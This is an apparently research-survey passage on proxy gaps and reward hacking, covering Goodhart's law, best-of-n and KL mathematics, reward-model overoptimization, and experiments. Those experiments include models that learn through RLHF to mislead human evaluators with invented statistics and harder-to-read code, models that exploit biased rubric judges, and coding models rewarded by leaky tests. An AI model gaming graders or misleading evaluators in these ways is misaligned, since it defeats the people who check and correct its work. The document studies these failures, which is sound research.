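COMPAS scores had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so these figures can be compared. The scores separate younger from older defendants about as well as they separate people with and without a rearrest. Some overlap is expected if young people reoffend more. Even a clearly higher AUC for rearrest would have shown only that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts age, and Coston emphasises that rearrest may itself be a poor proxy for crime.

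### Is an unobservable target a reason not to build the tool?

Researchers disagree about what to do when none of these methods can validate a label. Coston and colleagues take the stricter position that validity is a minimum requirement for justified use and must come before questions such as fairness. They criticise checklists of steps for developers to complete before release, because these presuppose that the tool will be released. They would first ask whether a predictive model is appropriate at all, and they treat refusing to build one as a real option.

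Mikhaeil and colleagues put more weight on making assumptions explicit. A regression on arrests already assumes something about how arrests relate to crime, but the assumption is hidden. In a measurement model, other people can see it and change it. They don't think this is enough for every application, and they say that prior beliefs about crime will always skew predictions of crime from arrests. They also warn that correcting for differences between groups may require information such as race, which the law may not allow a tool to use.

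A tool's critics also have to consider what would replace it. Judges can't observe total offending either, and their assumptions are harder to inspect. Liu and colleagues argue for judging a tool by its effects on decisions and outcomes, compared with what the institution would otherwise do. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. This approach avoids only part of the measurement problem, because officials can count how many people are in jail but still have to rely on arrests to find out whether the people they released committed new crimes.

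An unobservable target therefore doesn't rule out a tool, but justifying one takes more than stating the assumptions. It also depends on whether the decision would stay the same across the plausible range of label errors. In the bounding example, a prison service could safely plan support for at least 40% of the first group. It could not justify holding that group longer than the second because its members supposedly reoffend more, since the same records are consistent with both groups reoffending at equal rates.

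## When should stronger optimization widen the gap?

In an earlier example, training against a flawed label raised the proxy gap from 10 to 50 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same. In other cases, more optimization widens the gap while quality improves or declines. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the outputs that optimization favours.

### Picking the best of n answers

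Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a proxy. A model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Nothing is trained, and a larger n means more optimization pressure.

Suppose answer quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution.

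| n | Expected proxy score of the chosen answer | Expected quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap grows from 0 to 2.29, and quality rises all the way. An answer usually needs both quality and luck to get the top score. Quality and error vary equally here, so each contributes half of the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal distributions, which simplifies as follows when both averages are zero:

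expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error had twice the standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 answers would have an average score of 5.61 and an average quality of only 1.12. With half the standard deviation, its average score would be 2.80 and its average quality 2.24. More of the top score comes from error when the proxy is noisier, but in this model average quality never falls as n increases.

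A developer who knew both variances could multiply every score by the right fraction and predict quality correctly. That would close the gap, but the developer would still pick the same answer, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order.

The gap doesn't always grow, either. In Wahi's example, a proxy overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect which answer is selected, so the gap stays constant.

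### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it in order to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" there means a number that people try to raise, which in the terms used here is the proxy.)

Neither version explains why the relationship breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

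| Kind | What happens | Example in AI | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | Best-of-n with normal errors | Rises more slowly than the score |
| Extremal | Selection reaches outputs for which the old relationship no longer holds | Answers much longer than any that raters saw | Can fall |
| Causal | An intervention changes the proxy without changing the target | Adding a phrase that a grader always passes | Can stay the same |
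| Adversarial | Someone with different goals acts on the metric | Text written to persuade an LLM judge | Can fall |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Very tall players are better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal Goodhart with an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings may track wind damage well on ordinary days but poorly in a storm.

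A teacher who alters pupils' grades is an example of the causal kind, because the grades rise but the pupils learn nothing. The usual example of the adversarial kind is from colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect the money the authorities paid for dead ones. Gao and colleagues use the adversarial category for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They left it out of their analysis because models in 2022 weren't capable enough to do this, a reason that no longer holds.

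These categories overlap, and a developer can't always predict from the category whether quality will fall. The normal errors in the best-of-n example and the errors in the next example are both regressional, but they lead to very different results.

### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose a proxy measures quality perfectly for 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining answer contains a glitch that adds a random amount to its score, from hundreds to millions, regardless of the answer's quality.

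| n | Expected quality with normal errors | Expected quality with rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 16 answers, there is a 98% chance that none contains a glitch, so the developer nearly always gets the best one. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and the answer with the largest glitch then wins regardless of quality. With 10,000, the choice is practically random. A random sample of 200 answers would contain no glitches 82% of the time, and a developer who audited such a sample would conclude that the proxy was perfect.

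The errors in this example resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that heavy-tailed errors can cancel all the benefit of selection if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As a developer keeps raising the minimum score for accepting an output, the average quality of the accepted outputs eventually returns to the starting average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that proxy and target are even negatively correlated among the top scores when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the target's.

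Developers often use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model, but Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help. Suppose the starting model produces outputs with some huge error with probability q, and the new policy produces them with a larger probability a. If a is small, then

KL divergence ≈ a × log(a/q)

If an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces such outputs once in 100,000 attempts raises its average score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The policy gives ordinary answers 99.999% of the time, so its quality barely changes despite the higher score.

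This doesn't work when errors are normally distributed, because their tail shrinks so fast that the KL divergence needed to raise the average score this way increases with the size of the errors the policy exploits. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without bound.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary chatbot text looked approximately normally distributed. They also used an algorithm to search for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would raise the average score by only 0.03. This suggests light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings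 and larger reward models may behave differently. Even if the tails were heavy, that would only make a bad policy possible, and training might not find it.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, it may seem surprising that optimizing against them ever lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and quality are not independent. They give an example where the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has large random errors for answers within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors average zero at every level of quality. At very high thresholds, almost all the accepted answers are mediocre ones with lucky errors, so their average quality cannot exceed one standard deviation above the mean. (The paper gives the limit as 0. Its assumptions seem to imply 1, but either way stricter selection stops paying off.)

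### When the proxy and the target compete

Quality can fall below its starting level when raising the proxy uses up something that the target also needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a content recommendation platform. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. Only ad revenue is easy to measure. The designers use the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality as the proxy, leaving out diversity and well-being.

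Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and an algorithm then raises the proxy:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the algorithm trades a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, and everyone benefits. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers the total. The proxy starts far below the total because it leaves out two of the four attributes, so the change in the gap matters more than its size. The gap grows by 4 while the total rises and by another 10 while the total falls.

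Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under three conditions, optimizing a proxy for long enough makes the result worse than any level the designers name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whichever algorithm they use. First, the proxy must omit at least one thing that people care about. Second, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typically the case if each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or is harder to achieve. Third, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage.

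Answers of limited length involve similar trade-offs. A few reassuring words may improve medical advice, but a policy that keeps adding them eventually has to leave out warnings. The theorem assumes that optimization continues indefinitely, so a developer who stops in time keeps the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that designers can keep improving the result by regularly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, provided the algorithm moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.

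### Is any proxy safe to optimize?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the proxy's expected value can never lower the target's. Such a proxy would be safe under any amount of optimization pressure, but the paper shows that hardly any proxy meets this standard.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. The proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because no set scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

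The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its expected proxy score is 0.9 and its expected value to the owner is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy score rises to 1 and the value to the owner falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the target does or give them all the same score. This result is relevant to language models because they normally choose their words at random. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. Similarly, adding a person's neighbourhood to a predictive model can improve its predictions of rearrest but worsen its predictions of offending.

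Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find any of the policies that expose the problem, so the theorem doesn't predict that training will go wrong. They also prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. The theorem means that a guarantee against hacking has to involve some limit on the policies or on the amount of optimization, because the proxy alone can't provide one.

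### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide a guarantee of this kind. It starts from the correlation r between proxy and target on the outputs of the starting policy. If both have a standard deviation of 1 on those outputs, then

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It increases more than KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. To see why the bound holds, we can split the proxy into a part that follows the target and a remainder uncorrelated with the target. The new policy may favour outputs with a large remainder, but a move of χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √χ² standard deviations.

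In the best-of-n example with normal errors, r is 0.71. Picking the best of 4 answers raises quality by 0.73, of which the bound guarantees 0.32. From n = 13 onwards the bound guarantees no gain, although quality keeps rising. With a better proxy (r = 0.9), the bound still guarantees a gain of 0.66 at n = 16, where the true gain is 1.59. The bound is loose because it must hold for the worst kind of error consistent with the correlation.

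A developer also has to know the correlation r. In the glitch example, the true correlation is close to zero because the glitches are so large, but most audits of 200 answers would show a correlation of 1. A developer who relied on such an audit would think the policy could safely move any distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly than this report does, only for cases where optimizing a correlated proxy leaves the target below its starting level. In tasks with many steps, they compare the situations that the optimized and starting policies reach as well as the actions they take, because a small change in behaviour can lead to quite different situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes how their bound leads to a training penalty. The penalty's strength is the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 −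 r²), so a weaker correlation means a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Long tasks can also turn a small error into a large one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it rewards an intermediate step with a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a state where it has to wait a very long time before it can try again. It earns a higher average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step forever, so it never reaches the goal.

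Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of a very capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They argue that such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Acting at random is safe in their model because causing great harm takes competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

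The argument relies heavily on the assumption that pursuing an arbitrary objective very skillfully would be far worse than doing nothing useful. This is plausible for an agent that can make large changes to the world, but much less plausible for a model that can only choose between answers to a homework question.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how quality changes as optimization against a learned reward model gets stronger. Their 2022 experiment used models from the GPT-3 series, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use its design and formulas.

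Measuring quality at many levels of optimization would have required a huge number of human ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

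The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is overoptimization by the gold model's standard. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The number α describes how quickly optimization helps at the start, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The researchers chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

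Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers and returning to zero takes about 200 billion. A developer who uses best-of-n may therefore never see the worst of the decline.

In the first example in this section, where the errors are normal, quality stays close to 0.93 × d for every n in the table, so β is practically zero. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. They attribute most of β to the extremal kind, in which the reward model's scores become a worse guide as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. They note that independent normal errors alone could not have made the gold score fall.

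Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for smaller policies. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is not a suitable measure for comparing the two methods. In this experiment, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

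They also used the formula to predict the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If developers split a run of total distance d into k equal parts and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by β × d × log k. They did not test the prediction's assumption that α and β stay the same each time.

Later work has extended the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure and found that the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Wahi cites an analysis of selection methods in which quality can rise and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

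### How much optimization does the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the best achievable gain in reward grows roughly in proportion to

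√min(K, log M)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. With little optimization, K is smaller, so more data doesn't raise the limit. With a lot of optimization, log M is smaller, so further training is pointless.

They derive this from a simple model. There are many possible responses, and the reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. The starting policy chooses among the relevant ones without knowing their rewards, while the trained policy can use the M comparisons. Its expected gain then satisfies

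gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the limit from K, the starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice is normally distributed (ignoring prompts with no relevant response). Moving a distance K from that policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K).

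The number of comparisons limits how much a policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so choosing one of those others gains nothing on average. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the average of that maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

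The table shows the resulting limits, in standard deviations of reward, if 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt.

| Comparisons | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.83 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 |

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get reasonably close to these limits. Their method compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the order of the whole set. The policy can then choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. The gain is proportional to √min(K, log(p√(2M))) and, when K and M are large, is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. A similar result holds for noisy comparisons, as in the Bradley-Terry model, though the pattern may take more data to appear.

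To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They had a language model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, then paired the responses to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained the smaller models on amounts of data ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. They then used each trained model to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

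With the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peaks therefore grow very slowly with the amount of data. Statistical tests could not separate √(log M) from log M for this model, but they favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models when the labels had no noise. With enough noise to change a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. The results were similar when a method that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty replaced best-of-n.

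The practical advice is to let K grow in line with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify increasing the KL divergence by log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, that means choosing among about ten times as many answers. Increasing K more slowly loses some of the possible improvement, while increasing it faster is likely to make the policy start exploiting errors in the reward model.

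This rule gives how much K should change with the amount of data but not its starting value, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. The method that Aouad and colleagues use to approach the limit supports increasing K by only about 1.2 for ten times the data, half as much as the upper limit allows. The upper limit also levels off when K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), so it doesn't explain why the gold score should fall.

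The experiment has limits too. The fits describe how high the gold score gets, while the advice on K comes from the theory. The researchers found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer with only the reward model doesn't have. They also increased the data by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so collecting more comparisons on the same prompts may produce a different pattern.

### What a model in place of raters leaves out

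Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used a model in place of human raters, so their gold scores represent ratings. Their experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the ratings it learned from, but not the gap between people's ratings and what those ratings are meant to measure. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work, and give the example of raters who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future research.

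This omission can hide a large part of the gap. Suppose a rating equals quality plus an error by the rater, and the reward model's score equals the rating plus an error in learning. Quality and both errors are independent and standard normal. If a developer picks the best of 100 answers by the reward model's score, the expected results are

| | Score from the reward model | Rating | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
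| With learning error | 4.34 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| With enough data to remove the learning error | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

An experiment with a gold model would compare the first two columns. In the first row, it would show a gap of 1.45, half the true gap of 2.90. In the second row, it would show no gap, although the score still exceeds quality by 1.77.

In this example, more comparisons improve quality only up to a point, because the reward model also learns the raters' mistakes. The formula √min(K, log M) describes how far training can raise the ratings. If the raters' errors are systematic, quality may peak much earlier.

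## What happened to the gap in training experiments?

To tell whether training improves a model's answers or just their scores, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters or grader behind the reward. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used a second reward model, which can't reveal the raters' own mistakes. Some tasks have a better measure, such as an answer key or a much larger set of tests. Researchers can also deliberately add a bias to an ordinary LLM judge and record the score with and without it.

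### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to human evaluators when a model trains on their approval. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. Both models are now several generations old, so the numbers don't describe current models.

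For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Readers with no time limit had already established which answer was right. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

The rewards imitated human judgement. For the questions, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one trained on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

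After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
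| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so almost all of the extra approval was growth in the proxy gap. The gap also understates the damage, because it subtracts false fails from false passes, whereas the error rate adds them together. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6 points and the error rate by 15.6. If correctness stayed exactly the same, false passes rose by about 10.8 points and false fails by 4.8. The evaluators therefore got worse at recognising right answers as well as wrong ones. (With two options per question, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin.)

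Approval could rise without any rise in correctness because a convincing wrong answer earned the same reward as a convincing right one. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and included invented statistics that looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs could pass all three to five of those tests, even though the tests were never used in training. In one example, the model wrote a wrong program both before and after training. The later program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier one passed 58.3% of the full set.

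The researchers checked several other explanations for the rise in evaluators' errors. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the result was not caused by a few easily misled people. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the models could have improved, but the original reward did not require it.

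The results apply to evaluators with a few minutes per output, who might have caught more of the mistakes with more time. The study also compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show when the gap opened.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In simulated shopping advice, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results support Wen and colleagues' explanation but don't replicate their experiment, because they measure misleading language instead of evaluators' mistakes.

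### A judge with a known bias

LLM judges usually have several biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer, so it is hard to say when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric from 0 to 1. This is the clean score. A second judge checks whether the answer has a particular feature, and the model trains on

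rewarded score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

If the clean score stands for the target, the proxy gap is simply half the share of answers that have the feature.

The researchers tested four features: certain words, such as variants of "empower"; a warm closing phrase; praise for the answer itself; and a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with each feature as a bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Each of the eight settings had one run.

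Hacking appeared in six of them. Wang and colleagues defined its onset as the first training step where the gap reached about 0.1 and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and frequencies from 15% to 30%, and used the step that came up most often.

| Dataset and bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score before training | After training without the bias | After training with the bias |
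|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

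The benchmarks test the same domain as the training, HealthBench for the medical models and IFBench for the others. All six models did worse than the one trained without the bias, but only four did worse than the model before training. The other two, with the tone and word biases on HealthBench, improved slightly, so the bias took away most of the benefit of training in those runs.

A general benchmark might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, up from 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored some of the same features.

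The clean score has weaknesses too, because it comes from an LLM judge. Two of the researchers rescored answers from 24 training steps by hand and differed from the judge by 0.095 on average. That is about as large as the gap that marks the onset, although random differences would mostly cancel out over many answers. The losses on IFBench are stronger evidence, since a program can check whether its instructions were followed.

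Developers normally have no clean score to watch. Wang and colleagues therefore gave an AI agent the training logs with only the rewarded score and asked it to find when the hacking began. The agent's best version was within 16 steps of the onset in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the VerInstruct format run, where the hacking emerged gradually. A simpler monitor, which read three answers from each of 16 steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

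### Which biases did training find first?

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. They took the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and called an answer good if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio is

odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among other answers

For example, if the feature appears in 20% of good answers and 32% of the others, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and their ratio is 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, so training reinforces it along with whatever makes those answers good. When the ratio is low, the feature mostly appears in answers that score badly for other reasons, so training takes longer to favour it.

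Within each dataset, runs with a higher odds ratio always had an earlier onset. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.83, but six runs are very few, and some of the paper's own data conflict with this pattern. The researchers repeated two of the settings with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0 instead of 0.5, and also calculated the odds ratio from only the first 30 steps. In five of the six resulting comparisons, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench, yet its onset came much later (steps 262 to 316, against 70 to 133). These figures suggest that the relationship may hold within a dataset but is unreliable between datasets, although Wang and colleagues say that it holds for every size of bonus.

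Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the word bias on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Some features were also harder to produce. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, tone and self-praise in 95% to 100% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. The format also spread more slowly during training. The share of HealthBench answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

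The two settings without hacking were the warm tone on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare there for the model to discover in the available time. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, and few people would end a formatted list with a blessing. The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is. A feature that appears in 2 of every 1,000 good answers and 2 of every 1,000 bad ones has a ratio of 1, but the model will seldom produce it during training. The researchers did not extend these two runs to see whether hacking would eventually appear.

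### Leaky tests that did little harm

The clearest contrary evidence comes from a set of tests that developers use in practice. Rajan found wrong fixes in the training data of coding models but makes no claim about the effect of training on them, and cites *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* on that question. Zhang registered that paper's main analysis before collecting the data, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result.

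Zhang trained two versions of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. One version earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing a different set of about 105 per problem. Each version trained for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds. Zhang then used the larger kind of test suite to score both versions on 292 new problems.

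The version with the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but was only 0.20 points worse on the new problems, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points was acceptable. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also stayed within that limit.

Training added little or nothing to the proxy gap. The original tests passed many wrong programs throughout, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was already near its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow significantly.

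Errors in the gold label caused part of this gap. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were actually wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because the larger suite had faulty tests or used inputs the problem did not allow.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. In most of the cases Zhang checked, the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. For the problem with the most persistent leak, the model wrote 55 wrong programs, all different, so it had not settled on a trick. A right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed, every pass was false, so training rewarded only wrong programs.

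Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Meta models for longer, to 800 steps, and again found no growth in the gap. This is fairly strong evidence for the DeepSeek model. The test on Meta's model was weaker and would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

The result doesn't rule out some harm. Training improved the models by only about two points on the new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit of the estimate, would be roughly a third of that gain. The harm might also be greater on problems with leaky tests than the average suggests. The first model did 1.6 points worse on new problems of this kind after training on the original tests, and the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better, but neither result is firm.

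Before training starts, developers can identify the problems that will produce many of the false passes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. On problems that this check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2% on the others.

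### Do models learn to follow the grader?

The models in these experiments may simply have learned habits that earned rewards. A more capable model might instead work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. These versions had received no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released in 2025. The study tests one way a proxy gap could grow, but does not measure a gap.

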